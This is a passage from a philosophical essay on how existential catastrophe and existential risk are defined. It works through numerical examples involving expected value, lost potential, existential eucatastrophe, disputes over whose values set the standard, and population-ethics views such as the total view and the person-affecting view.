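These verdicts still follow under Greaves's requirement that the loss be permanent. If the future has negative expected value from every later date onward, the sneeze passes the same comparison at each of those dates.

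The definition can give implausible results even when D is positive. Suppose that humanity has a 51 per cent chance of a future worth +100 and a 49 per cent chance of one worth −100. D is then 2, and the threshold is 1.8. An event that moves one percentage point of probability from the good future to the bad one reduces expected value from 2 to zero, so it counts as an existential catastrophe, although the odds have barely changed. The test gives sensible results only if D is large compared with the effects of ordinary events.

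D may also be undefined, because some probability distributions have no expected value. For example, a future might be worth −2 with probability 1/2, +4 with probability 1/4, −8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds either −1 or +1 to the sum, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever and the inequality cannot be evaluated.

In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson raises a related problem for longtermism, the view that in many important decisions the best options are those that most improve the far future. He argues that the moral and empirical premises people commonly use to support longtermism imply that, in practice, no available option is ever better than any other. If he is right and we keep those premises, preventing extinction would be neither better nor worse than allowing it.

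### Other benchmarks

Greaves grants that her definitions pick out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad. People who doubt that extinction would be so bad will probably still want a concept of existential catastrophe, since they are likely to regard a permanent worldwide tyranny as one. Greaves expects the right benchmark for them to depend on why they think extinction would not be so bad.

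She gives the example of people who think extinction would be no loss because humans do so much harm to other animals. They could use the value of human lives alone as the benchmark. Suppose future human lives are worth 50 and the harm to animals is worth −60, so that D is −10. At α = 0.9, the threshold becomes 0.9 × 50 = 45. A tyranny that made human lives worthless and left the harm to animals unchanged would cause a loss of 50, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Extinction would raise total value by 10, so it would not count. Someone with these beliefs should accept both conclusions.

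A simpler repair is to require that the loss be greater than zero, which the word "loss" arguably already implies. This excludes the sneeze and the reform, but when D is zero or negative, even a tiny loss would still qualify.

Another repair is to measure losses against the absolute value of D. With D at −8, the threshold would be +7.2. An event that removed the 10 per cent chance of the good future, leaving −20 for certain, would lower expected value by 12 and would qualify, which seems right. But this repair doesn't help when D is zero or when good and bad prospects nearly cancel out, because the size of D can be tiny even when the difference between a good future and a bad one is enormous.

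### Potential on the same numbers

A definition based on potential classifies extinction differently when D is −8, if "potential" means the best future still possible. That future is worth +100, and extinction reduces this to zero. Extinction therefore destroys all of humanity's potential and is an existential catastrophe under this definition, even though it raises expected value by 8.

Ord's own account of potential is close to this reading. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, an online post about how the main terms overlap, quotes a passage from his book in which he understands potential in terms of all the futures that remain open to humanity. These include futures that people could eventually achieve by means they have yet to invent. A future with a 10 per cent chance, or even a much smaller one, is open in this sense.

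The best-future reading therefore also makes an assumption about value, but a much weaker one than the inequality does. It requires at least one possible future to be better than extinction, whereas the inequality requires the average of all possible futures to be better.

Even the weaker assumption could be false. The same post quotes an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with suffering on an astronomical scale, in which suffering fills a quarter of the universe and happiness fills the rest. This future could fulfil humanity's potential only if the happiness outweighs the suffering. If no amount of happiness can outweigh such suffering, and every attainable future would contain it, then even the best attainable future is worse than extinction, and extinction destroys no potential.

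If the future has no positive value, Bostrom's 2013 definition and Ord's would give different results. Bostrom lists premature extinction separately from the destruction of potential. Ord leaves it out as redundant because he thinks extinction already destroys humanity's potential. That is true only if humanity had some good potential to lose. If every possible future is worse than extinction, premature extinction still meets Bostrom's definition but no longer meets Ord's.

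### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom has given two different answers to whether extinction must be bad to count as an existential catastrophe. In 2002, he considered whether humanity might one day decide to die out, as supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hope. He thought this unlikely, but said it should not count as an existential disaster if it really were better not to exist, as Silenus tells King Midas in the Greek myth. He wrote that his definition of a "bang", his term then for sudden extinction, implicitly assumes that it is not worse to be alive. On this view, a collective suicide is an existential disaster only if the people who choose it are mistaken.

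In his 2013 paper, Bostrom denied that it is a conceptual truth that existential catastrophes are bad. He also counted premature extinction as an existential catastrophe even when it is benign. His 2013 definition allows this because "premature" can refer to how early extinction comes rather than to the value of the years lost. Someone who thinks humanity's future would be dreadful can agree that an engineered virus that killed everyone next year would be an existential catastrophe, but argue that it would be for the best.

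The 2013 position is easier to use in an argument. Under the 2002 rule, people must settle whether human life is worth continuing before they can call an extinction an existential disaster. The claim that such disasters are bad is then true by definition, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts it. The disadvantage of the 2013 position is that it allows for a benign catastrophe, which sounds like a contradiction.

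Greaves discusses the same choice in general terms. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her in correspondence that a purely descriptive definition, one with no evaluative words, might have advantages. Some scientific settings discourage explicit value judgements. A descriptive definition also lets people with different values agree on which events are existential catastrophes while disagreeing about how bad those events would be, whereas an evaluative definition lets them agree that existential catastrophes are terrible while disagreeing about which events qualify. Greaves thinks neither arrangement is clearly better for discussion. She adds that the only existing definitions that are purely descriptive are those that cover only extinction.

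Bostrom's definition is therefore only partly descriptive, because its clause about lost potential relies on the word "desirable". Even so, the clause does not make every existential catastrophe bad in expectation. The future in the earlier example has an expected value of −8, from a 10 per cent chance of +100 and a 90 per cent chance of −20. A lock-in that left humanity alive for ever in a condition worth exactly zero would permanently destroy potential for desirable development, because it would remove the chance of +100. It would also remove the chance of −20, so expected value would rise by 8.

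### What presupposes a valuable future

The claim that existential risk presupposes a valuable future is not equally true of the term's meaning, the expected-value test, and the case for prioritizing existential risks.

Whether the meaning of "existential risk" presupposes a valuable future depends on the definition. Definitions that simply name extinction, including the extinction clause in Bostrom's 2013 wording, do not presuppose one. His 2002 rule does, since it assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. Definitions in terms of lost potential presuppose only that some good future is possible, however unlikely. People can therefore use the term "existential catastrophe" without believing that the future will probably go well.

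The claim that existential risk presupposes a valuable future is true of the expected-value test. The inequality counts extinction as an existential catastrophe only when D is positive, and it separates great losses from trivial ones only when D is also large. Anyone who uses the test is therefore taking a position on how good humanity's prospects are.

The usual argument for prioritizing extinction risk multiplies a reduction in the probability of extinction by D, the loss that extinction would cause. Lowering the probability by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × D, which is a gain of 1 if D is 100 and a loss of 0.08 if D is −8. This argument depends on the future having positive value, but there are other arguments for reducing extinction risk that do not.

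Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, argues that reducing extinction risk could be good even if the future would be worse than extinction. The dangers that could kill everyone could also cause global catastrophes that leave survivors, and Rozendal expects such catastrophes to make the long-term future worse. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, and a pandemic would cause extinction with probability 0.1 and otherwise leave survivors with a future worth −15. The expected value of the future with the pandemic is 0.9 × (−15) = −13.5. If the future without the pandemic is worth −8, preventing the pandemic gains 5.5, even though extinction alone would have been better than that future.

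This argument works only if the survivors' future is sufficiently worse. If it were still worth −8, the pandemic's expected value would be −7.2, and preventing it would be a loss of 0.8. The conclusion therefore depends on Rozendal's claim about what happens after a catastrophe short of extinction.

Even if the expected future is bad, there is also a strong reason to prevent some catastrophes that do not involve extinction. When D is −8, an event that removed the 10 per cent chance of +100 and made −20 certain would lower expected value by 12, which is more than the size of D. The value of preventing it depends on the difference between one surviving future and another, whether or not such futures are on average better than extinction. A person can also oppose extinction because killing eight billion people would be a terrible wrong, whatever their descendants' lives would have been like.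 That argument can make extinction risk important, but it does not rely on the long future, which accounts for most of the loss in the usual argument.

### The choice of baseline

Even when the future is valuable, the same event can be an existential catastrophe by one measure and not by another. Suppose extinction is worth zero, the best attainable future is worth 100, and the expected value of the future is 50. A lock-in then fixes humanity in a condition worth 30.

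| Baseline | Value of the baseline | Loss from the lock-in | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 50 | 20 | 40 per cent |
| Best attainable future | 100 | 70 | 70 per cent |

If an existential catastrophe must destroy more than half of the baseline value, the lock-in qualifies when the baseline is the best attainable future, but not when it is expected value. The share of expected value lost also depends on humanity's prospects beforehand, as it did for the optimist and the pessimist. If expected value had already fallen to 10, the lock-in would be a gain of 20, although it would still fall 70 per cent short of the best attainable future.

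The value of preventing the lock-in depends on what humanity would have without it, and neither percentage determines that value. In the original case, humanity would have its ordinary prospects, worth 50, and not a guaranteed future worth 100, so prevention is worth 20. A campaigner who claimed 70 would also be counting the benefit of reaching the best future, which avoiding the lock-in does not by itself deliver.

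Like the inequality, these calculations use only differences between outcomes, so neither they nor the sign of D depends on an absolute zero of value, a point at which a world is neither good nor bad in itself. If we add 100 to every outcome in the example where D was −8, the possible futures are worth 200 and 80, extinction is worth 100, and the expected value of continuing is 0.10 × 200 + 0.90 × 80 = 92. Every number is now positive, but D is still 92 − 100 = −8. A "valuable future" here means one that is better in expectation than extinction.

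The percentages require a lower reference point as well as a baseline. The table uses extinction as that point, so losing everything means falling to the value of extinction. If the lower point were instead a terrible future worth −100, the expected value would start 150 above it. The loss from the lock-in would still be 20, but that would be only about 13 per cent of the distance. The choice of reference points can therefore change an event's label without changing the size of the loss.

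### Whether a missed gain is a loss

If one event can destroy most of the expected value of the future, another can greatly increase it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the second kind of event an existential eucatastrophe, and the chance of one an existential hope. Humanity's escape from a dictatorship is an example of a eucatastrophe. They took the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

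Their main example is the origin of life, which may have made the Earth's future far more valuable in expectation. More generally, they include getting past any "great filter", an unlikely step on the way to advanced intelligent life. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a plausible past case and lists the settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI as possible future ones.

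Greaves defines an existential eucatastrophe as an event that adds a great deal of expected value, at least roughly as much as humanity's future already had. This definition also depends on the sign of D, the expected value of that future. If D is −8, extinction raises expected value by 8, which is greater than −8, so extinction is an existential eucatastrophe if the definition is read literally.

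Cotton-Barratt and Ord noticed that failing to achieve a great gain is itself an existential catastrophe if the baseline is the best possible future. They prefer to call this a failure to achieve a eucatastrophe, because people find it more natural to think about events than about things that never happen.

Greaves examines the question with a simple model in which S is some great achievement, such as settling space. The future is worth 100 with S and 20 without it, and extinction is worth zero. The result depends on how likely S was to begin with.

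| Probability of S | Expected value beforehand | Gain if S happens | Loss if S never happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 24 | 76 | 4 |
| 50 per cent | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 95 per cent | 96 | 4 | 76 |

If S is as likely as not, it would be a large gain if it happened and a large loss if it didn't, so making S more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. If S is almost certain, its failure would be a catastrophe, but its success would only be what people already expected. Success would be a eucatastrophe if S were very unlikely, and failure would then change little. A missed gain therefore counts as a loss in expected value to the extent that people had reason to expect it.

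Cotton-Barratt and Ord also associate reducing existential risk with identifying and averting particular threats, and increasing existential hope with bringing about a world that is well prepared for whatever comes. Greaves finds this connection obscure, because if what comes is another threat to humanity's survival, preparing for it is simply a way to reduce existential risk. She leaves open whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that people could do much to bring about.

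Failing to achieve something unlikely can be an existential catastrophe, although the table could suggest otherwise. Greaves says that it would not be one if failure was already very close to certain, but how close depends on how valuable success would be. Suppose that S has a probability of only 1 per cent but would make the future worth 10,000, and that the future is otherwise worth 10. The expected value is 100 + 9.9 = 109.9. If S never happens, the value falls to 10, a loss of about 91 per cent. By the inequality, this failure would be an existential catastrophe even though it was 99 per cent likely.

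In an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper, one reader doubted that a similar case, in which an event removes a small chance of something enormously valuable, was a catastrophe. Someone replied that Bostrom has exactly this situation in mind, because humanity may have only a small chance of settling the galaxy while that chance accounts for much of the expected value of its future. By this reasoning, an event that ended the chance would be a catastrophe even if billions of people went on living good lives.

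The reply is persuasive about an event that eliminates the 1 per cent chance, since people could have reason to prevent it. It is less persuasive if the chance is simply never realised. Greaves notes that one can avoid calling such a failure an existential catastrophe by requiring a catastrophe to be an event in the ordinary sense. Humanity's never founding a self-sufficient settlement on another planet would then not qualify, because it is not an event, but an event that made settlement much less likely still could.

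## Whose values decide what counts as a loss

The calculations so far have assigned numbers to whole futures, such as 100 for one in which humanity settles space and 20 for one in which it does not. Those numbers depend on a judgement about what is good, and people disagree about what is good. Bostrom acknowledged this difficulty in his 2013 paper. A risk is a prospect that someone evaluates negatively, so whether something is a risk, and how serious it is, depends on the evaluation.

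### Bostrom's choice of standard

We could judge losses by the preferences of a particular agent, such as the head of a government. Bostrom thought this might suit an adviser whose job is to help that agent decide. He chose a normative evaluation instead, which uses the values we would be ethically justified in assigning to the outcomes, because he wanted to know what a society's priorities ought to be. The two standards can give opposite results. A dictator who takes over the world would want a regime that nobody can ever overthrow, and would count a successful revolt as the loss. The dictator can be wrong about that by a normative standard.

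Moral philosophers disagree about which normative evaluation is correct, and Bostrom did not try to settle the matter. He worked with a simplified family of views. On these views, people's lives usually have significant positive value, two similar lives have twice the value of one, and a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. These assumptions come close to the total view. Bostrom used them for his main argument but said that one could relax them.

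The choice of standard affects some of Bostrom's four classes of catastrophe more directly than others. Human extinction and permanent stagnation are descriptive, since they depend only on whether humanity died out before technological maturity or survived without ever reaching it. Two people with opposite values could agree that humanity had stagnated. Flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a value judgement about whether a mature civilisation is "dismally" flawed, or whether its prospects were good before it ruined them.

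### Replacement by machines

One of Bostrom's examples of flawed realisation is a civilisation of machines without conscious experience. The machines replace human beings and become richer and more capable than any society before them. Technology reaches maturity and intelligence that originated on Earth survives, so the outcome is a catastrophe only if we judge that wealth and capability are worth little without experience.

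Greaves makes an exception for unconscious machines that go on to create many beings with good lives, because she ultimately wants the long future to contain many beings with high welfare.

Whether each case counts as a loss depends on what has value. The table is based on the assumptions that humanity would otherwise have flourished and that whatever replaces it lasts as long and reaches as large a scale.

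| What has value | Rich civilisation of unconscious machines | Unconscious machines that create many beings with good lives |
|---|---|---|
| Good experiences, whoever has them | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Knowledge and achievement, even if nobody experiences them | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| The continuation of human life and culture | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

People who hold these three views could agree on every fact about the machines, including whether they are conscious, and still disagree about whether a catastrophe had happened.

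Values also affect definitions that look descriptive. Greaves's corrected definition of extinction refers to life that is both intelligent and sentient. If the beings that the machines create are sentient but not intelligent, like contented animals, no such life would remain, so this would be extinction under her definition. But it need not be a catastrophe under the aim she calls more fundamental. She chose "intelligent" and "sentient" because she thinks those properties matter morally, and she would follow the aim where they fail to track what matters.

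### Technological maturity as the measure

Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation depends on values in the same way. Anyone can check whether a civilisation has reached technological maturity, but someone first had to decide that this was the thing to check. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to that decision. They wrote as members of two of the field's main research institutes, at Oxford and Cambridge, and they argue that its most influential definitions come from a "techno-utopian approach" made up of three beliefs:

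- Transhumanism, which sees value in moving beyond present human nature, for example through much longer lives or digital minds.
- Total utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce.
- Strong longtermism, which they describe as the claim that we may in some situations have to choose whatever we expect to be best for the long-run future.

They present this approach as an ideal type, so they do not claim that every author holds all three beliefs.

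Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. In Bostrom's scheme this is permanent stagnation, and so it is an existential catastrophe, as extinction in a nuclear war would be. Someone who cares most about equality or living within the Earth's limits might consider it one of the best futures possible.

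Bostrom saw that his definition had this consequence. Cremer and Kemp (2024) quote him as saying that we should not blame technology for existential risks, because on his definition failing to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster. He concludes, "Without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risk would therefore be nil." This conclusion follows from how he defined the term, so it gives anyone who rejects the definition no reason to develop technology.

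Ord's definition does not mention technological maturity, but he warns of "desired dystopias", in which an ideology has corrupted people's choices so far that they might, for example, give up technological progress altogether. It is unclear how to tell a corrupted choice from a considered one. If giving up progress is itself the evidence of corruption, then the inhabitants' agreement could not count in favour of that choice, however widespread it was.

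Cremer and Kemp overstate their case when they say that the definition equates the billion-year plateau with extinction. Two events can belong to the same class without being equally bad. Suppose that the expected value of the future was 1,000,000, the plateau is worth 1,000, and extinction is worth zero. The plateau then loses 99.9 per cent of the expected value and extinction loses all of it, so the plateau is still better. But the difference is only a thousandth of what is at stake, so someone who accepts those figures should put almost as much effort into preventing the plateau as into preventing extinction. Someone who valued the plateau at 900,000 would calculate a loss of only 10 per cent and would not call it a catastrophe.

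They also write that, under Bostrom's classes, anything short of fully exploiting the available matter is a failure. But Bostrom describes maturity as a level of capability, so a civilisation that could settle the galaxy but preferred to stay at home would have reached it. Whether staying at home is a dismal flaw depends on the standard of value. It probably is on the total view, if settlement would have allowed vastly more good lives, but it is not on many other views.

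### Potential and care for future people

The philosopher Émile Torres, once a longtermist and now one of the movement's best-known critics, has made related objections, including in a 2021 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. *Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay that draws on Torres's work, makes the point that longtermism differs from caring about the well-being of future generations because it also relies on an idea of humanity's potential. People on the billion-year plateau, for example, have good lives and pass on a habitable planet, so someone concerned for future generations has little to object to. The plateau is a catastrophe only by comparison with what humanity could have become.

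Torres has also argued, as has Peter Singer, that if the potential at stake is vast enough, almost any action to protect it can seem justified, and problems that do not threaten it can seem insignificant. Any mistake in the standard for what counts as a loss would then have enormous consequences.

Torres also complains about who decides what "potential" means. In an interview for Inverse's *The Future of Earth*, Torres said that many longtermists hesitate to say what fulfilling it would involve, and that some propose working out humanity's fundamental values in a later period of reflection. Torres called that plan a "bizarre and implausible nonstarter".

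In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit replies to Torres that longtermists do not mean anything mysterious by "potential", and that transhumanism, expansion into space and total utilitarianism are not inherent to longtermism, though some longtermists have good reasons to support them. This is a fair reply for longtermism in general, and it also works for Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, which allows any standard of value. It does not work for Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation, which is defined by the level of technology, however good life is.

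Part of the dispute about space is factual. Torres has argued that settlements spread across space would grow apart and come into conflicts that no common government could contain. If that is right, even a total utilitarian might want humanity to stay on Earth. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply in the same journal, accepts that discussions of space settlement should consider the risk of suffering, but finds Torres's picture largely flawed. It warns that taking this picture too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

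### Assumptions in the vocabulary

Some people who accept the total view also object to the field's terminology. Arepo's civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the Sun dies could come about because everyone had accepted a view of population ethics that does not aim to maximise total welfare. Universal acceptance of a rival moral theory would then count as an existential catastrophe. Arepo strongly favours theories that add up welfare, but calls this result "needlessly biasing".

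Any definition that refers to value has similar results. Someone who thought that spreading through space would be terrible could, for the same reason, call it a catastrophe if everyone came to accept the total view. The unfairness arises when one side's standard becomes part of the term's ordinary meaning. Critics who think the plateau would be a good future must then either argue that the experts have misapplied their own term or defend a future that is called an existential catastrophe.

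"Humanity" is another disputed word. In the discussion of Arepo's post, a commenter called Fai asked why longtermists write about "future people" and not about all sentient beings. Another commenter, Pablo, quoted Ord, who says that his focus on humanity does not exclude the value of other animals or of humanity's successors. Ord singles out humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and so the only ones that can set out to make the world better. Fai answered that the word still leads readers to think about humans, whatever caveats an author adds. Pablo partly agreed, noting that "humanity's potential" can suggest the value that humans might experience when Ord means the value they might create. A future with ten billion happy people and a trillion suffering farm animals could look excellent if we count only what humans experience, but terrible if we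 count everything they bring about.

What counts as an existential loss also depends on the choice of scale. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom relies too heavily on his own criteria for what is truly existential, and that researchers on existential risk pay remarkably little attention to the large literature on genocide. The destruction of one people removes only a small fraction of humanity's expected value if others can create as much value in its place. Someone who believes that each people and its culture are irreplaceable will reject that condition.

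### Leaving the standard open

Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid committing to one ideal by leaving "value" undefined. When a reader objected that their definition of existential catastrophe seemed to rely on something close to utilitarianism, they replied that what counts as one does depend on the moral framework, which seemed appropriate, but that the definition was not tied to any particular framework. In the same discussion, they also described value as "deliberately subjective".

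Another reader thought this made the term too flexible, since irrefutable proof that Jesus was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe for Christians. The answer was that the definition uses objective probabilities so that discoveries don't count as catastrophes. If salvation was never available, proving this doesn't lower anyone's chance of it. That answer works for someone who values salvation, but not for someone who values a world of believers, which the proof would destroy.

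Cremer and Kemp argue that authors who leave the standard of value open tend to adopt one without saying so. In the last chapter of *The precipice*, Ord dwells on expansion into space. He also counts the permanent loss of civilisation as a catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp complain that nobody has explained why farming, cities, writing or states should make humanity more likely to fulfil its potential. One possible explanation is that a world of foragers would support far fewer people and could not deflect an asteroid, but this too assumes that more people or a longer future would be better. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's explicit commitments in one respect, because readers can see what they are being asked to accept.

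They also find a circularity in Ord's proposal that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level and only then undertake a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Before that reflection, we would not know what threatens our potential, so we could not tell whether we were safe. The circularity is only partial, because an asteroid strike that killed everyone would end nearly every future that anyone might choose after reflecting, so people can prevent it without knowing which future they would choose. But they point out that keeping options open can only mean keeping the morally valuable ones, and for some policies, people disagree about which those are before the reflection begins. A transhumanist may see a slowdown in technology as a threat to humanity's potential, while others see the danger in speeding it up.

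### Agreement and moral uncertainty

Defenders of the concept can reply that very different moral outlooks condemn the central cases. Greaves points to work by Samuel Scheffler and Stefan Riedener on why premature extinction might be enormously bad for reasons other than welfare. Riedener has written on existential risk from a Thomist Christian standpoint. Few outlooks would approve of a permanent worldwide tyranny. Cremer and Kemp accept most of this for extinction, but they deny that it supports the claim that most of what matters lies in the far future, since someone who rejects that claim can still oppose extinction out of duty to past generations or because of the suffering it would cause. The agreement about extinction and tyranny also does not extend to the plateau or to a decision never to leave Earth.

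In disputed cases, the calculation can include uncertainty about values. Suppose a human future is worth 500, and a civilisation of unconscious machines is worth 1,000 if achievement matters without experience and zero if it does not. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that achievement matters without experience gives the machine civilisation an expected value of 300. Replacing humanity with the machines would then lose 200, or 40 per cent of the human future's value, which is a serious loss but below a threshold of one half.

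A weakness of this method, which Cremer and Kemp also identify, is that total utilitarianism tends to outweigh other views once the future population is large. On the total view, the plateau is a loss of 999,000. Suppose that on a rival view it is a gain of 1,000. Someone who gives the total view a probability of only 5 per cent calculates an expected loss of 49,950 and an expected gain of 950, so the view they think 95 per cent likely to be right has almost no influence on the result. The expected loss exceeds the expected gain whenever the probability of the total view is above 0.1 per cent.

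The calculation assumes that a unit of value on one theory equals a unit on the other, and philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. Rescaling the theories so that the plateau is equally important on each would make the rival view easily outweigh the other, but choosing the scale is also a value judgement.

Cremer and Kemp think that people outside the field should have a say in these judgements. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes total utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Because the second survey covered only one organisation's members, it cannot establish how many other people would accept transhumanist ideas, and Cremer and Kemp say this is unknown. They also grant that an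 unpopular view may be true.

They therefore argue for public deliberation partly on grounds of legitimacy, since everyone has to live with the risks, and partly on grounds of accuracy. For accuracy they rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of individually stronger ones. But the problem-solvers in Hong and Page's model all agree on what makes one solution better than another, and people who disagree about whether the plateau is a catastrophe do not. The argument from legitimacy is stronger. Even if Bostrom is right to look for the correct standard rather than defer to anyone's preferences, it doesn't follow that whoever claims to have found it may impose risks on everyone else.

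### Which events qualify, or how bad they are

A definition could leave values out by listing events in neutral terms, such as the death of every human being. This would cover less, since it leaves out tyranny unless someone adds it. Greaves notes that people who replace evaluative words with descriptive ones rely on their own beliefs about which cases matter. For example, "the permanent end of technological progress" is a descriptive item, but only some people would put it on the list.

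Greaves is right that a descriptive definition moves the disagreement from which events qualify to how bad they are. But her converse claim, that people who share an evaluative definition will agree about how bad the events are, doesn't hold for definitions that measure a loss as a fraction of the future's value. Suppose one person values the future at 1,000,000, and another, who gives little weight to anything beyond the next century, values it at 100 on the same scale. Both think extinction would destroy all of that value, so they agree that it would be an existential catastrophe, but they disagree by a factor of 10,000 about how bad it would be. Using the same label can hide that disagreement, especially when someone argues that existential catastrophes deserve priority over everything else.

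Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends partly on value judgements, so people who use it can disagree about how bad extinction would be and about whether a civilisation of unconscious machines would count as an existential catastrophe.

In practice, Greaves and her opponents recommend similar things. She would keep the concept evaluative and use it to select particular events, such as a lock-in caused by artificial intelligence, which researchers could then study in more neutral terms. Cremer and Kemp would study the likelihood of extinction and global catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. The two sides differ mainly over who should select the events, since Cremer and Kemp want surveys and citizens' assemblies to influence the choice.

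Separate estimates would also prevent a common misunderstanding. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although it also includes collapse and dystopia. Suppose a forecaster gives a 6 per cent chance of extinction, a 5 per cent chance of a permanent tyranny and a 4 per cent chance of a permanent but happy plateau, with no overlap. The total of 15 per cent is useful only to people who regard all three as catastrophes. If the forecaster publishes them separately, someone who would welcome the plateau can leave it out and get 11 per cent.

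## Whether lives that never begin can be a loss

People who agree that a future would be good can still disagree about whether extinction would be a loss of that future. When a warehouse burns down, its owner is poorer. But if humanity died out next year, the people who would have lived in the year 3000 would never exist, so nobody would be deprived of those lives.

The difficulty is that the people of the year 3000 exist in only one of the two histories we compare when we ask how bad extinction would be. Every expected loss concerns something that has not happened yet, and a firm deciding whether to buy sprinklers also compares two possible futures. But the firm's owner exists in both, so we can ask in which of them she is better off.

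A loss can be *for someone*, leaving a particular person worse off, or *of value*, making the world worse whether or not it leaves anyone worse off. A warehouse fire usually causes both. Lives that never begin are easier to describe as a loss of value, but philosophers disagree about whether the world can become worse without becoming worse for anyone.

### The argument from the total view

The most common argument for counting those lives has four premises:

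1. If humanity avoids early extinction, a very large number of people will probably live in the future.
2. Taken together, their lives would contain more good than bad.
3. The total view is correct, so more total welfare makes an outcome better.
4. The loss from an event is the value of what would have happened without it, minus the value of what happens with it.

It follows that the loss from extinction would include the welfare of everyone who would have lived later, as well as the remaining years of everyone alive at the time. Premises 1 and 2 are predictions, and someone who accepts the total view could still reject them. Premise 4 is the usual way of measuring a loss from a baseline. The ethical dispute is about premise 3. On the total view, creating a person with a welfare of 50 does as much good as adding a total of 50 to the welfare of existing people. The millionth generation from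 now also adds as much value as the next one if it is as large and as happy.

In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead holds that it is important that people exist in the future, that additional periods of flourishing do not have diminishing value, that we should not discount future benefits, and that we should maximise expected value in one-off gambles with low probabilities and high stakes. He concludes that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority. Someone can accept some of these positions and reject others, and rejecting any one of them can shrink the loss from extinction. Suppose future people matter, but each century of flourishing adds half as much value as the one before. If the first century is worth 100, the whole future is worth at most 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200, however long it lasts.

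Many philosophers reject the total view because of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, a write-up of an interview with a Cambridge philosopher, explains the steps that lead to it. The argument starts with 1,000 people who each have a welfare of 10. Adding another 1,000 people with a welfare of 8 seems to make things better, since their lives are good and nobody is worse off. Giving all 2,000 people a welfare of 9.5 seems better again, since it is more equal and raises the total from 18,000 to 19,000. So 2,000 people at 9.5 are better than 1,000 at 10. Repeating these steps leads to the conclusion that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than the original 1,000 very happy people.

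The philosopher Owen Clifton raises a related difficulty in an abstract published by Queen's University. Extinction matters terribly if it prevents a utopia but not if it prevents a dystopia, yet the dystopia might contain more total happiness. For example, a utopia of 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 10, has a total welfare of 100 billion, while a dystopia of a trillion people, each with a welfare of 1, has a total of a trillion. On the total view, the extinction that prevented the dystopia would be ten times as great a loss.

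The argument about extinction does not need all of premise 3, because other theories also count future lives. On a critical-level view, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some positive level, such as 5. Losing a future of people at 10 would then still be a great loss, but losing a future of people at 1 would not. The view has troubling results of its own, and Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, points to its "sadistic conclusions". It can imply that creating one miserable person is better than creating ten people whose lives are worth living. With a critical level of 5, adding one person at −10 lowers the value of the world by 15, while adding ten people at 2 lowers it by 30.

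In Appendix B of *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) also considers views based on average welfare. Suppose the average over everyone who has lived so far is 10. If future people also averaged 10, the overall average would stay the same however long the future lasted, so extinction would be no loss. If people in a very long future averaged 20, extinction would leave the overall average almost 10 points lower than it would otherwise have been. On an averaging view, extinction is therefore a loss only if the future would be better than the past, which is a stronger condition than the future being good.

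### If nobody exists, nobody is deprived

On the person-affecting view, every loss must be a loss for someone. Extinction is worse for the people it kills, but a person who never exists has no interests to harm.

The usual account of why death is bad seems at first to support the view that lives that never begin can be a loss. Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us, because while we exist it has not come, and when it comes we no longer exist. Many philosophers reply that death harms people by depriving them of the life they would otherwise have had. If a woman dies at 30 who would have lived happily to 80, her loss is the value of the longer life minus the value of the shorter one. Those fifty years never happen, so on this account merely possible goods can count towards a loss.

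But these are fifty years of *her* life, and we measure the loss by comparing two lives of the same person. We can't make that comparison for someone who is never born. If existing is better for Ada than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for her. But if she had never existed, there would have been no Ada for it to be worse for. The comparison with death shows that years that never happen can be a loss, but it does not show that people who never exist can suffer one.

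In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge the assumption that possible people can have no claim on us. They draw on a suggestion from Parfit's late work that coming into existence can be *good for* a person without being *better for* her than never existing. For example, we can say that Ada's life is good for her without comparing it to her never existing. If that is enough to give us a reason to create her, extinction would withhold a great many benefits. This reason could still be weaker than our reasons to help existing people, so the position does not commit anyone to the total view.

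A defender of the total view can also answer more directly by denying that every loss must be a loss for someone. The best support for this answer is what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government can conserve natural resources or use them up. The choice affects who is born, so after two centuries the two policies lead to entirely different people. Conservation leads to 1,000 people with a welfare of 10, and depletion leads to a different 1,000 with a welfare of 1. Nobody in the poorer world is worse off than they would have been, because none of them would otherwise have existed. Yet most people think depletion has the worse result.

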